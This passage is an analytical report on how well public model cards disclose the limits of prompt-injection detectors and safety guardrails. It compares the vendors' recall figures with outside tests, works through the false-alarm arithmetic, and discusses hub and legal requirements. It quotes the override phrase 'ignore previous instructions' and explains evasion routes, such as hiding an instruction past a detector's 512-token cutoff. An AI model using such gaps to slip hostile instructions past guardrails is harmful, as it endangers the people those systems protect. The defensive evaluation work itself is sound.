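Only two cards address overlap between training and test data, and both do so by stating that the test data came from different datasets. This helps, but public collections of attacks can copy from one another, so two datasets may share texts. An individual developer, alvi42, went further for *Prompt Injection Guard*, merging four public datasets and removing near-duplicates before setting aside 1,754 examples for testing. The card reports a recall of 1.00, but the test examples came from the same four datasets as the training examples, so the test did not cover unfamiliar sources. The card has no limitations section. Young (2025), in *Evaluating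 the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, found that ten public guardrail models all did worse on newly written prompts than on prompts from public collections.

The most useful warnings, such as concrete failure cases and conditions of use, don't always come from large developers. On the card of *DeBERTa Prompt Injection Guard*, a model with seven downloads a month, thirtyninetythree (2024) warns that the phrase "ignore previous instructions" may set off a false alarm when someone uses it legitimately, and advises users to combine the detector with other defences.

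### From one general caveat to three specific limits

The card for version 1 of Protect AI's detector was apparently generated automatically and then edited, since its tags include "generated_from_trainer" and it has the heading "Intended Uses & Limitations" from the Transformers template. The developers replaced the placeholder under that heading with a warning that the model might not perform well on styles or topics missing from its training data. This warning, like "may produce errors", applies to almost any model.

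For version 2, Protect AI listed three specific limits (in the card as it stood in December 2024):

- The model doesn't detect jailbreaks.
- It doesn't handle prompts in languages other than English.
- It raises false alarms on system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives an AI assistant.

A company can act on each of these three limits, for example by adding a separate jailbreak detector and exempting its own system prompts from screening. The third is the most complete because it includes both the kind of input affected and the direction of the error. The second doesn't include the direction, and none includes an error rate.

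Protect AI left an important limit out of its list of limitations. The sample code cuts every text off at 512 tokens, somewhat under 400 English words, and the detector never reads the rest. Many emails and most web pages are longer than that. A programmer might notice the setting in the code, but a manager who reads only the limitations section would miss it. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 has the same limit, but Meta states it and advises users to split longer texts into segments and scan each one.

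The version 2 card also shows that version 1 was less accurate on unfamiliar prompts than its original card suggested. The original card reported 99.99% accuracy on the developers' own evaluation set. When Protect AI later tested version 1 on prompts from datasets that weren't in the training data, it was 94.8% accurate. The error rate rose from one in 10,000 prompts to roughly one in 19. Version 2's accuracy also fell, from 99.93% on its own evaluation set to 95.25% on the unfamiliar prompts.

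Version 1 made about 1,040 errors on those 20,000 prompts and version 2 made about 950, a slight improvement. The description of the model's limits improved much more.

### Three tests of the same detector

The version 2 card gives a recall of 99.74% on the unfamiliar prompts. Two other developers have tested Protect AI's detector and obtained far lower figures.

| Who ran the test | Test | Result for Protect AI's detector | Tester's interest |
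|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI | 20,000 prompts from datasets not used in training | Catches 99.74% of attacks | Made the detector |
| Storey and McCardle | 116 texts from a public dataset | Catches 36.7% of attacks | Publish a retrained version of it |
| Meta | Attacks on AI agents in a simulated workplace | Prevents 22.2% of attacks | Makes a competing detector |

*NSPL DeBERTa Prompt Injection Detector v1* (Storey and McCardle, 2026) compares version 2 with a model made by training it further. The reported percentages are consistent with a test set of 60 attacks and 56 harmless texts, in which version 2 caught 22 attacks (36.7%) and raised no false alarms. Its true catch rate for texts like these is probably between 26% and 49%, so chance can't explain the gap between 36.7% and 99.74%.

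Language may explain some of the misses. The dataset comes from deepset, and the card for PromptLayer's *deberta-v3-base-injection* lists English and German as the languages of deepset's own detector. If the test includes German attacks, some of the misses are ones Protect AI had warned about. Developers also disagree about what counts as prompt injection, so Protect AI may not regard all 60 texts as attacks its model should catch.

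Storey and McCardle's own model caught 49 of the 60 attacks, with one false alarm. They had trained it on 546 other texts from the same dataset, an advantage version 2 lacked, so the improvement would probably be smaller on other datasets. For a combination of detectors that includes the new model, their card also reports recall and F1 on other datasets, but not precision. On one set of 1,044 texts, the recall of 98.7% and F1 of 80.5% imply a precision of about 68%, so almost a third of the alarms were false.

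Meta tested Prompt Guard 2 in AgentDojo, an environment where AI agents carry out tasks while attackers' instructions appear in the data they read. The larger model prevented 81.2% of attacks and the smaller one 78.4%. The card reports 22.2% for a competing detector, which it lists as "ProtectAI" without a version number, so that figure may belong to either version of the detector.

Meta measured how many attacks each detector prevented when its false alarms reduced the agent's usefulness by 3%. A detector that flags many harmless texts needs a stricter threshold to stay within that limit, so it misses more attacks. Protect AI's 99.74% came with many false alarms, as the next calculation shows, so the two figures could both be correct.

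Both outside testers had a model of their own to promote, so neither was neutral. Still, the two tests used different methods and both found that the detector missed most attacks, whereas a company that reads only Protect AI's card would expect it to miss about one in 400. The company should test the detector on messages like its own before it removes any other defence.

Meta's figures for Llama Guard 4 look much less impressive, but they agree better with an outside test. According to the card, the model catches 69% of harmful English answers, wrongly flags 11% of harmless ones and has an F1 score of 61%. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) compared their own new guardrail with 34 others and measured an F1 score of 63% for Llama Guard 4 on English answers from a public test set.

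The close match is partly luck, because the two test sets differ. Oblakov and colleagues also gave each guardrail the answer without the question, which may have put Llama Guard 4 at a disadvantage. The model missed 69% of harmful answers in Russian, which isn't among the eight languages on Meta's card. A user who had read that list would have known not to rely on the model for Russian.

### Why most alarms may be false

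The version 2 card gives a precision of 91.59%, so about nine in ten alarms were correct in Protect AI's test. Precision depends on how common attacks are, so this rate is very unlikely to hold in a buyer's own product, though a buyer could easily assume it will.

Protect AI doesn't state how many of the 20,000 prompts were attacks, but its other figures imply that about half were. For every 100 attacks, the model caught 99.74 and missed 0.26. Its precision of 91.59% means 8.41 false alarms for every 91.59 attacks caught, or 9.16 per 100 attacks. Adding the misses gives 9.42 errors per 100 attacks. The model misclassified 4.75% of all prompts, so attacks must have made up 4.75 / 9.42, or about 50%, of the test.

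There were therefore about 10,090 attacks and 9,910 harmless prompts. The model wrongly flagged about 924 of the harmless ones, a false positive rate of about 9.3%. In most products, far fewer than half of all messages are attacks. The next table shows what happens to 10,000 messages if the recall and the false positive rate stay the same.

| Share of attacks | Attacks caught | False alarms | Correct share of alarms |
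|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,987 | 466 | 91% |
| 10% | 997 | 839 | 54% |
| 1% | 100 | 923 | 10% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 931 | 1% |

When 1% of messages are attacks, only about one in ten flagged messages is an attack. A company that blocks every flagged message would block more than 900 harmless ones to stop 100 attacks. If an employee reviews the flagged messages instead, most of the work is releasing harmless ones.

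The larger Prompt Guard 2 model would do better at this attack rate. Its card reports 97.5% recall in English at a 1% false positive rate, so it would catch about 98 attacks and raise 99 false alarms, and about half of the inputs it flagged would be attacks.

Real messages may be easier or harder to classify than those in a test. Version 2 raised no false alarms on the 56 harmless texts in Storey and McCardle's test. With a false-alarm rate of 9.3%, the chance of that result would be less than one in 200, so those texts were probably easier to recognise as harmless than Protect AI's. A product whose users write similar texts would have far fewer false alarms than the table suggests.

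Google's card for ShieldGemma 2 gives the share of harmful images in each test alongside precision and recall, so readers can do this kind of calculation.

| Type of image | Harmful share of test | Precision | Recall | Implied false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit | 39% | 87.6% | 89.7% | 8.1% |
| Dangerous | 67% | 95.6% | 91.9% | 8.6% |
| Violent | 32% | 80.3% | 90.4% | 10.4% |

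The filter's precision is much higher for dangerous images than for violent ones, partly because the test for dangerous images contained twice the share of harmful images. If that share had been 32%, as in the test for violence, the precision for dangerous images would have been about 83%. The false positive rates are much closer together, and each test had only about 500 images, so the remaining differences may be due to chance.

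A card that gives only one summary score doesn't show where the model is weak. IBM lists ten F1 scores for detecting harmful content, from 1.0 down to 0.45, but no false positive rates. It labels the test with the lowest score "xstest_RR" without explaining what the test contains or why the model did so badly on it. Users learn that the model has a serious weakness, but not which inputs to keep away from it.

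A detector can have a high AUC and still miss most attacks at a low false positive rate. The AUC is the probability that the detector gives a random attack a higher score than a random harmless text. The first Prompt Guard had an AUC of 0.987 in English but caught only 21.2% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%. For other languages, Meta reports only the AUC. The smaller Prompt Guard 2 model has an AUC of 0.942 in those languages, so its recall at a low false positive rate could be poor.

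### Harmless texts with alarming words

Average false positive rates also don't show which people get blocked. Attacks often contain words such as "ignore" and "command", and a detector can learn to react to the words themselves. The sample code in the PIGuard card includes a harmless question about whether a certain command is safe to run, which a programmer might ask an assistant every day.

PIGuard measures false alarms with 339 harmless texts that contain words common in attacks. leolee99 reports that the accuracy of leading detectors fell to about 60% on these texts, which means the detectors wrongly flagged about 40% of them.

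The researchers chose the texts to be difficult, so such a detector wouldn't necessarily flag 40% of ordinary messages. But a company whose customers ask about programming or computer security would receive many messages like those texts. If it had only an average false positive rate from mixed test data, it would underestimate how often the detector would block its customers.

The researchers designed PIGuard to avoid this failure, and the card claims a 30.8% improvement over the best earlier model. However, the card gives more information about the weaknesses of rival detectors than about PIGuard's own. It doesn't state how many of the 339 texts PIGuard still flags, and it has no section on limits.

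### Verdicts that change when documents are added

Many AI assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means they search a collection of documents and add the most relevant passages to the user's question before answering. If the documents are harmless, a filter that reads the combined text should reach the same verdict as it would on the question alone. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether filters do this. The researchers work at Carnegie Mellon University, Oracle, Amazon and other organisations, none of which makes the filters they tested.

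In one study, five filters judged each of 6,795 harmful questions twice, first with the question by itself and then with five passages from Wikipedia added. Three of the filters were versions of Llama Guard, and the other two were general-purpose OpenAI language models instructed to act as filters.

Depending on the filter, the verdict changed for 3% to 24% of the questions, with an average of 10.9%. On average, 72% of these changes were from "unsafe" to "safe", and each of those was a new error because all the questions were harmful.

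Llama Guard 4 was the least stable. Its verdict changed for 24% of the questions when the documents were present. In about 90% of those cases, roughly 1,470, it let through a harmful question that it had caught without the documents. In the other 160 or so, it caught a harmful question that it had previously missed. Overall, the share of harmful questions it missed rose by about 19 percentage points.

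Adding a single document caused much of the change in the filters' verdicts, and random documents disrupted Llama Guard 4 more than relevant ones did. The filters also changed their verdicts on harmless questions. Telling the filters about the added documents did not help much, and neither did having the OpenAI models reason for longer.

The results differed when the filters judged an assistant's answers. Verdicts changed in 5% to 15% of cases, and Llama Guard 4 was the most stable of the three Llama Guard models. The scores on Meta's card come only from judging answers, although Meta tells users they can also screen questions, or both. Meta reports that in some internal tests, screening questions reduced safety violations more than screening answers did but also raised the refusal rate more. It gives no figures for either effect, and the card includes no warning about added documents.

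A developer could easily act on such a warning by having the filter check the user's question before the assistant adds any documents, and by using a separate detector to look for hidden instructions in the documents.

### Limits on other pages

Some limits of Llama Guard 4 are public but missing from its card. *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, a page of Meta's developer documentation, states that the model doesn't support AI-generated images, that text submitted with an image should be in English, and that the model isn't designed to judge an image without text.

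The Llama Guard 4 card does not disclose that screening generated images is unsupported, which is a serious omission. A company that runs an image generator might well choose the model for this purpose, since the card describes a filter for text and images that can check a model's output. ShieldGemma 2 would be a more natural choice, because Google trained it partly on synthetic images and recommends it for image generators.

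Meta's card for Prompt Guard 2 has the clearest threat model of the eight. It defines an attack as an explicit attempt to override earlier instructions, in text from either a user or a third party. But this definition leaves out hidden requests that don't override anything. The first Prompt Guard had a separate "injection" label for those, which Meta illustrates on the hub with a request to recommend one product over all others. Meta dropped the label from version 2 because it found the objective "too broad to be useful".

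Meta's documentation page *Llama Prompt Guard 2* describes the new version as a replacement for the old one "for all use cases". The page mentions that a label from the old version is gone, but doesn't explain what users lose with it. For example, a shop that used the label to find hidden advertising in product reviews would lose that protection by upgrading.

Users can sometimes get a gap in a card fixed by asking. The ShieldGemma models compare content with a written policy, and Google warns on the ShieldGemma 2 card that the model is highly sensitive to the policy's wording. The cards for the earlier, text-only models originally gave the wording for hate speech but not for the other categories. AmenRa asked on the hub where to find the rest (*Policy rules definition*), and a maintainer added it to the cards.

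### The hub's most downloaded model

Falconsai's explicit-image detector was the most downloaded model on Hugging Face in 2025, according to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*. The model's page shows 6.16 million downloads in a month. Many of these may come from automated programs, but even a small share of that total would make the detector one of the most widely used filters on the hub.

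The card has a limitations section with text in it, so most of the large counts would record its limitations as documented. The only limitation listed there is that performance may vary on other tasks. That doesn't help a website that wants to screen profile pictures, which needs to know whether the model mistakes medical photographs, paintings or beachwear for pornography, and whether it works equally well on drawings and on people with different skin colours. A disclaimer at the end advises users to assess the model for their own purposes, but doesn't suggest what to look for.

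Falconsai reports an accuracy of 98.04%. The evaluation duration and speed given on the card imply a test set of 16,000 images, exactly a fifth of the 80,000 in the dataset, so the test images probably came from the same collection as the training images. At the reported accuracy, the model misclassified 314 of the test images.

As with poteminr's jailbreak detector, the card doesn't show how many of those errors were false alarms and how many were misses. If half of the test images were explicit, the filter could be flagging 3.9% of ordinary images or missing 3.9% of explicit ones, and a children's website might find the second unacceptable. The automatically generated card for perrytheplatypus's *falconsai-finetuned-nsfw-detect*, a retrained version of the filter, is even less informative. It gives a perfect 1.0 for accuracy, precision and recall.

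### Weaknesses that appear on the next version's card

Falconsai (2026) has since released a new edition. Its card describes a larger training set that helps the model classify classical art and medical images correctly, which suggests that the earlier version had trouble with both. Falconsai also warns that ideas of what is explicit vary between cultures and advises users to adjust the threshold accordingly. Users of the original needed to know about limits like these, but its card mentions none of them. The new card still lacks a false positive rate.

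Protect AI and Meta also reported weaknesses of their earlier detectors on the cards for newer versions. Protect AI's version 2 card shows that version 1's accuracy dropped from 99.99% to 94.8%. The version 1 card still shows 99.99%, beneath a link to the newer model. Meta's card for Prompt Guard 2 lists the first Prompt Guard's recall as 21.2%.

Developers have a reason to disclose a model's weakness only in the card for its replacement. Disclosing it earlier may put users off and help attackers, but once a better model exists, the weakness gives users a reason to upgrade. Developers may also discover the weakness only while working on the replacement. In either case, people who stay with the old model need the information but are the least likely to read the new card.

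Meta tells developers to move to Prompt Guard 2, but the first version's record on the hub still shows 4.49 million downloads. On Meta's own English test, the first version misses almost four in five attacks at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with one in 40 for the larger Prompt Guard 2 model.

### A developer that documents its own weak results

The technical report on HiveTraceGuard-Pro, Oblakov and colleagues' guardrail for Russian and English, covers nearly everything on the checklist. It even gives the decision rule, which is that the model outputs whichever label, "safe" or "unsafe", has the higher score, and notes that the developers didn't adjust the rule for each language.

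Its threat model covers hidden instructions from any source, as long as they are in the message that the guardrail reads. Oblakov and colleagues state that an instruction in a retrieved document is out of scope if the guardrail doesn't receive that document. They also say they didn't test attacks that depend on earlier messages in a conversation, or attackers who adapt to this model. A developer who reads this knows to send retrieved documents through the guardrail and to keep another defence against adaptive attackers.

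The report also includes unfavorable results. Across all the tests, the model wrongly flagged 26.8% of harmless items and missed 15.6% of harmful ones. Its false positive rate was only 1.6% on ordinary Russian requests but rose to 26.2% on one type of altered text. Two of the 34 other guardrails had a higher overall score, and two more overtook it when the researchers left out three test sets they had written.

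Oblakov and colleagues report that HiveTraceGuard-Pro caught 99.9% of Russian prompt injections on one of their own test sets, the best result of the 15 models compared. They also disclose that at least 27.1% of that test set overlaps with the training data. Without that disclosure, the result would look as reliable as the 99.74% on Protect AI's card.

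## Templates, prompts and platform rules

Hugging Face recommends model cards but doesn't require them, so developers choose whether to write a limitations section. Hugging Face and outside researchers have tried to encourage them to write one with templates, reminders and examples. Few of these efforts have been tested, and the results so far are modest.

### Why the limitations section stays thin

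Hugging Face's *User Studies* describes a 2022 survey in which eight people ranked the sections of a model card. They agreed that the sections on uses and on risks and limitations were the hardest to write. Yet they ranked bias, risks and limitations second in the order they would read the sections.

Only two of the eight respondents were machine learning engineers; the others included a lawyer, an executive assistant and a research intern. The reading order is weak evidence, because respondents mostly followed the order of the sections in the survey. The difficulty of writing about limitations is more plausible, because a developer can copy training settings from a file but has to test a model, or remember how it went wrong, to describe its failures.

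Hugging Face responded with a writing tool that inserts ready-made text into the limitations section. The text comes from the cards of popular models of the same type, with a default version for models of unknown type. Hugging Face reports that the tool led people to create more cards, but gives no figures. Ready-made text can remind a developer of common problems, but if the developer leaves it unchanged, the section is filled in without anyone having examined the model.

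### A reminder beside the code

Bhat and colleagues tried to prompt developers to document a model while they were still building it. Their tool, DocML, works inside JupyterLab, a program in which data scientists write code, run it and keep notes in a single document. DocML displays the sections of a model card next to the code, with a short description of each and links to good examples. When the developer exports the card, DocML lists any sections that are still empty.

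The researchers recruited 16 people who had each shared at least one model, and gave the tool to eight of them, chosen at random. Everyone learned about model cards beforehand. Each person received code and a deliberately poor model card that contradicted the code in three places. They had about 20 minutes to choose between two models and complete the card, and another 20 to train a new model and update the card to match.

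Three of the eight people with the tool wrote about ethics, compared with none of the eight without it. If the tool had no effect, all three would end up in the tool group by chance one time in ten. Because of a technical fault, one of the three could use the tool only at the end of the second task. Without that person, the count is two of seven against none of eight, and both would end up in the tool group by chance one time in five.

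The tool didn't help people find errors. The group with the tool corrected 9 of the 24 contradictions in its cards, and the group without it corrected 10.

Three people added useful text on ethics. Two disclosed that their model used race and ethnicity as inputs, and the third listed sensitive inputs and discussed how the model might affect two groups of people. By Bhat and colleagues' account, none of the three reported an observed error.

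The experiment also couldn't measure how a reminder affects developers who never think about model cards, because both groups had just heard about them. The effect in everyday work could therefore be larger, or it could be smaller because people learn to ignore the reminder.

### What a good card earns its developer

Developers might need less prompting if better cards brought them more users. The best evidence on this is an experiment by Liang and colleagues in which 42 models received detailed new cards and 92 similar models didn't. A Hugging Face employee wrote the cards and uploaded them in two batches, a week apart.

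Downloads of the 26 models in the first batch rose by 2.2% (95% confidence interval −1.5% to 5.9%), about the same as the 2.4% rise in the control group. Downloads of the 16 models in the second batch rose by 29.0% (10.6% to 47.5%), while downloads in the control group did not change significantly.

Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first batch. But the holiday, on 24 November 2022, fell within the three-week count after each upload, so it doesn't explain why only one batch improved. With 16 models, a few that became popular for other reasons could account for much of the 29% rise. The average rise across all 42 models was about 12%, which is encouraging, but a developer couldn't count on it.

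A clear code example probably attracts users, but a frank limitations section might put them off. Someone who reads that a model "misses most attacks in German" may choose a competitor whose card doesn't mention German.

### What the missing cards would cost

The employee needed 40 minutes per card on average. The next table applies that time to several groups of models, assuming 2,000 working hours a year.

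| Models | Number | Hours | Working years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 500 most downloaded | 500 | 333 | 0.2 |
| Models behind about half of all downloads, 2020 to 2025 | 2,875 | 1,917 | 1 |
| Models with more than 100 downloads | 97,940 | 65,293 | 33 |
| All public models in the 2026 AIBOM study | 2,942,466 | 1.96 million | 981 |

A hub could easily pay to document the first two groups of models. The work would take thirty-three working years, which is a lot for volunteers but feasible for a large company. Software that drafts cards would lower the cost, and many of these models already have usable cards.

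However, the 40 minutes cover only writing. Testing a prompt-injection detector on long emails, other languages and harmless messages with alarming words would take extra time, and those tests would supply the substance that a vague limitations section lacks.

### Two longer templates

Neither standard template has a field for a threat model. Two recent proposals add many fields, but none for a threat model.

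*Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (Appel, 2025) proposes adding a tenth section, with five fields, to the original model card. The last column of the table lists what each field would add to the card of a detector that anyone can download.

| Field | What the developer describes | Value on a detector's card |
|---|---|---|
| Risk analysis | Sensitivity of the data, breadth of deployment, who has access, what attackers could gain | Shows how attractive a target the model is |
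| Training and evaluation data | Sources, and steps taken against malicious examples | Could reveal overlap between training and test data |
| Model security | Defences built into the model, and any watermark | Little, unless the defences affect detection |
| Stealing and inference attack mitigations | Query limits, monitoring of users, logins, secure storage | None once people run their own copies |
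| Security testing | Whether anyone has attacked the model, and the results | Could reveal attacks that the detector misses |

Appel is mainly concerned with attacks on the model itself, such as stealing it or corrupting its training data, but a detector's buyer wants to know which attacks on other systems the detector will catch. Appel explains that a threat model covers an attacker's knowledge, capabilities and goals, but none of the five fields covers all three. Protect AI could have completed the risk analysis for version 1 of its detector without mentioning that jailbreaks were out of scope.

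There is no field for failure cases either, although security test results would include some. Appel does propose asking about known successful attacks on datasets. The same question on model cards would have been more useful than query limits.

The safety card that Chae and colleagues propose is much longer. They wrote it for general-purpose open-weight models.

| Part | What the developer discloses |
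|---|---|
| Identity and deployment | Intended and out-of-scope uses, access to tools, assumptions such as a lack of monitoring |
| Heritage | The original model, other models that influenced the training, synthetic data |
| Alignment | How the developer trained the model to behave safely, whose feedback it used, any deliberate attempts to break the safeguards |
| Observed safety behaviour | Responses to harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injection; medical, legal, crisis and child-safety topics; bias; how easily users can remove the safeguards |
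| Test scores | Benchmarks and methods (optional) |
| Known limitations | Known failure modes, areas without enough testing, other unknowns |
| Derived models | What later developers must test again |
| Related documents | Policy, licence, safety contact and procedure for reporting problems |

A missing failure case would be much easier to notice on this card, which has a space for known failure modes with the instruction "be specific". A reader would notice if that space were blank. The separate space for untested areas may be even more valuable, because an individual developer with no testing budget can fill it in within a minute. From an honest entry such as "Not tested in any language except English", a company can see what to check.

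The safety card would also help with compressed and fine-tuned models. Later developers may refer to the original model's card but must not copy it word for word, and must repeat the safety tests after significant changes.

The template would still not reveal that a threat model is missing. Its questions on prompt injection cover whether the model resists hidden instructions, which suits a chatbot. A detector's card needs to explain whose instructions the detector should recognise, in which texts, and which attacks it leaves to other defences. The template also makes test scores optional, although a detector's recall and false positive rate are the figures its buyers need most. Adding a few lines for guardrail models would solve both problems.

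Neither proposal includes a test on developers. Appel recommends having some teams in an organisation use the new section, then attacking their systems and other teams' systems to compare how often the attacks succeed. The safety card has dozens of boxes and blank lines, so completing it properly would take far longer than 40 minutes. Many uploaders would probably give up or tick whatever looks best.

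### What users ask

Before testing Gemini as a writer of model cards, the same team studied what people ask about models on Hugging Face. For *Answering User Questions about Machine Learning Models through Standardized Model Cards* (Toma, Grewal and Bezemer, 2025), they collected 11,278 discussions containing questions, from May 2022 to January 2024. They read a random sample by hand and found 419 separate questions.

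A complete card following Mitchell and colleagues' template would have answered 178 of these questions (42.5%). About half of the 178 concerned basic details, such as the licence or how the developer had trained the model. None fell under ethical considerations or caveats. Ten fell under out-of-scope uses, but those users wanted to know how the model differed from others or which one to choose.

Most of the remaining questions were practical. Users asked how to run the model (82 questions), what an error message meant (41), whether a new version was coming (36) and how much memory they needed (19). In 22 cases, the answer was already on the card.

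A developer who lets users' questions guide the documentation will therefore write better instructions but still leave out the model's failures. Users may still need to know about these failures even if they don't ask about them. When a model won't load, the user sees an error message and goes to the forum, but nothing prompts a question when a detector misses an attack.

Users do ask about some scope limits. Toma and colleagues used software to group all 11,278 discussions by topic, and found 515 about maximum text length and 349 about language support. These users probably just wanted the model to work, but the same limits determine whether a detector can process all of an email and handle the language it is written in.

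Asking questions in a model's discussions is also an unreliable substitute for a good model card. Of all the discussions, 3,252 (28.8%) were still open with no reply. Most of those that received a reply got it within a day, and questions that waited longer were unlikely to get one. Often only the model provider could answer, so users of an abandoned model may have nobody to ask.

### What a hub could require

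A hub controls the upload form, the model's page and the search results, so it can do more than recommend a template. Hugging Face already has most of the tools it would need to do this but uses them for other purposes.

| Tool | Current use on Hugging Face | Possible use for limitations |
|---|---|---|
| Upload form | Recommends fields such as licence and language | Require tested languages and maximum input length |
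| Template | Fills a new card with placeholders | Label the page "No limitations stated" until someone replaces them |
| Warning | Covers pages tagged as unsuitable for all audiences | Flag detectors with no recall or false positive rate |
| Search | Filters by task, language, licence and dataset; ranks trending models by visits and likes | Filter for models with documented tests |
| Outside results | Shows benchmark scores from other users with a "community" badge | Show failures found by other users |

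A simple field can encourage uploaders to document their models, as licences show. Uploaders can pick a licence from a menu, users can filter by it, and 85% of the 500 most-downloaded models have one. Choosing a licence is much easier than describing a failure, so the same approach wouldn't produce good descriptions of a model's limitations, but it could work for short facts, such as the decision threshold used in a test.

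Hugging Face staff member lunarflu proposed the audience tag for one model in *Add "Not for all audiences" (NFAA, similar to NSFW) tag to model*, and that model's page now has the warning. Staff could do the same for detectors without test results, starting with the most popular.

A developer whose script downloads a model by name doesn't see the warnings on the model's page. Chae and colleagues suggest making people acknowledge safety information before they download a model. Uploaders on Hugging Face can already restrict access and set conditions, but requiring acknowledgment for every model would interrupt many automated downloads. The requirement would make more sense for the few models with serious known failures.

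Hugging Face could also write the cards itself. According to its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*, it already writes cards covering biases and out-of-scope uses for the platform's most-downloaded models. It has clearly missed some, including Falconsai's image filter.

Rules on one hub can push uploaders to another. Civitai, a site for sharing image generators, banned models that imitate real people after pressure from payment processors. Users then uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, as 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports. A documentation rule would probably drive away far fewer people than a ban, because uploaders could comply in minutes and keep their models up. But if the documentation took hours to complete, hobbyists might well move.

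### The burden on volunteers

If a hub demanded a long safety card from every uploader, some volunteers would stop sharing their work and others would enter meaningless text.

Chae and colleagues discuss the related objection that compulsory disclosures such as privacy notices cost a lot and seldom help consumers. They reply that people who download models have more technical knowledge than ordinary consumers, and that voluntary rules may prevent stricter regulation. They also want templates to nudge developers without overwhelming them.

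The first reply concerns readers, so it doesn't make the card any easier to write. Their suggestion that requirements should grow with a model's capability and risk is more helpful to volunteers. A hub could require almost nothing for a model with ten downloads, a few facts once downloads pass some threshold, and test results for any popular model that claims to detect attacks. A student's flower classifier would then need no safety card, while Falconsai would have to report false alarms and misses separately.

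### Text written to fill a box

Requiring a field guarantees only that developers write something in it. They can meet the requirement with "may produce errors" or with three fluent paragraphs of general warnings generated by a language model. Chae and colleagues call attention to "safetywashing", in which an organisation looks safer by disclosing information that does little for safety.

Proposed checks on model documentation include outside audits, reviews by the hub and community benchmarks. Another argument is that selective disclosure becomes harder when the card, the acceptable use policy and the licence must agree. This argument is weak because one developer usually writes or chooses all three documents, which can agree while omitting the same failure.

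Outside checks would help more than compulsory fields. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (Jiang, Synovic and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 12 engineers who used models from Hugging Face. The engineers described both missing information and models that performed worse than claimed. A compulsory field addresses only the missing information. Results from a named test at a stated threshold address both problems, because another user can repeat the test and post a different result. If Hugging Face displayed such results for detectors, a visitor to Protect AI's page could see the developer's recall figure next to the much lower one reported by Storey and McCardle.

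### Whether published failures help attackers

Appel warns that security information on a public card could help attackers design better attacks, and offers no solution. The concern is reasonable, because if a card states that a detector ignores everything after 512 tokens, an attacker can put the malicious instruction at the end of a long email.

Software developers have faced this problem for decades, and many follow coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to the developer, who has a limited time to fix it, often about 90 days. The details then become public so that users know why they need to update. Chae and colleagues' safety card would support private reporting because it includes a safety contact and a procedure for reporting problems.

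The practice doesn't transfer perfectly to models. A programmer can often fix a software flaw by changing a few lines, but a detector that misses attacks in German may need new data and more training, and the new version may still miss some. Secrecy also protects a downloadable detector less than it protects a company's private system, because an attacker can run a copy, try thousands of messages and see which ones get through without the developer finding out. The 512-token limit is already public in Protect AI's sample code.

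The best policy therefore depends on how much detail a disclosure contains. Buyers need to know which kind of input causes errors, the direction of the errors and their approximate rate, and an attacker could discover most of this with a few experiments. Buyers rarely need the exact wording of an attack that always works, so a developer can withhold that until a better version is ready. Also withholding the general weakness mostly hurts the people who rely on the detector, because they won't know to split long emails or add a second check.

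Once a better version is out, the old model's card needs the warning too. Hugging Face lets developers add a banner that links to the successor, but users can't learn from the link alone what is wrong with the old version. Protect AI could add one sentence to its first detector's card giving the lower accuracy reported later.

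## What the law requires of models on public hubs

No law in the European Union or the United States requires every model on a public hub to have a model card. Which laws apply depends on the model's size, the purpose it is sold for, whether anyone earns money from it, and what the seller claims in advertisements. A small free model can fall outside all of these laws, while a company that sells the same model may have to comply with several.

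### One small detector

Suppose a hobbyist in the EU takes RoBERTa, a small language model that Facebook released in 2019, and fine-tunes it to detect prompt injection. The hobbyist uploads the detector under an open-source licence, with a model card that has no limitations section. A year later, a software company downloads the detector, builds a program around it, and sells the program to businesses whose AI assistants answer email.

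Some of the laws below depend on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common estimate is six operations for each parameter and each token of training text. For realistic numbers, the example borrows from a detector of AI-written text that two Norwegian students built on RoBERTa. Sivesind and Winje, in *Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models*, report one pass through 20,000 texts, and the model has 125 million parameters. If every text had 512 tokens, the most that RoBERTa can read at once, the fine-tuning took

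6 × 125 million × 20,000 × 512 ≈ 7.7 × 10¹⁵ operations.

A graphics card that sustains 10 trillion operations a second would finish in about 13 minutes. Facebook's original training of RoBERTa took far more computation. It ran for 500,000 steps of about 8,000 passages, each up to 512 tokens long, which comes to roughly 1.5 × 10²¹ operations.

| Legal threshold | Operations | Multiple of the fine-tuning | Multiple of RoBERTa's original training |
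|---|---|---|---|
| EU guideline for a general-purpose model | 10²³ | 13 million | 65 |
| EU presumption of systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 1.3 billion | 6,500 |
| California's definition of a frontier model | 10²⁶ | 13 billion | 65,000 |

The estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten without changing any legal result.

### General-purpose models under the EU AI Act

The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose AI models has applied since 2 August 2025. These models can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and other developers can build them into their own products. Under European Commission guidelines published in July 2025, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. The hobbyist's detector meets neither condition, since its training took fewer operations and it only sorts texts into two groups.

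Article 53 requires the provider of a general-purpose model (roughly, whoever develops it and puts it on the market) to prepare two sets of documents. Annex XI lists the contents of the first set, which is for the authorities if they request it. Annex XII lists the contents of the second, which is for developers who want to build the model into their own systems. The annexes cover the four parts of a safety-relevant limitation unevenly.

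| Part | Annex XI, for authorities | Annex XII, for developers |
|---|---|---|
| Scope limits | Intended tasks, acceptable use policy | The same, plus maximum input size |
| Failure cases | Methods for finding limitations, only for models with systemic risk | No item |
| Threat model | Adversarial testing, only for models with systemic risk | No item |
| Conditions of use | Technical requirements for integration | Technical requirements for integration |

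Annex XII's item on maximum input size is useful because Protect AI left this limit out of its detector's limitations section. Annex XII has no separate item for failure cases, but Article 53 also requires the documents to give developers a "good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. A provider who knew about a serious failure and left it out would have trouble meeting that standard.

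The provider doesn't have to publish either set of documents, only a summary of the training content. It could therefore comply fully and still leave the limitations section of its model card on the hub empty.

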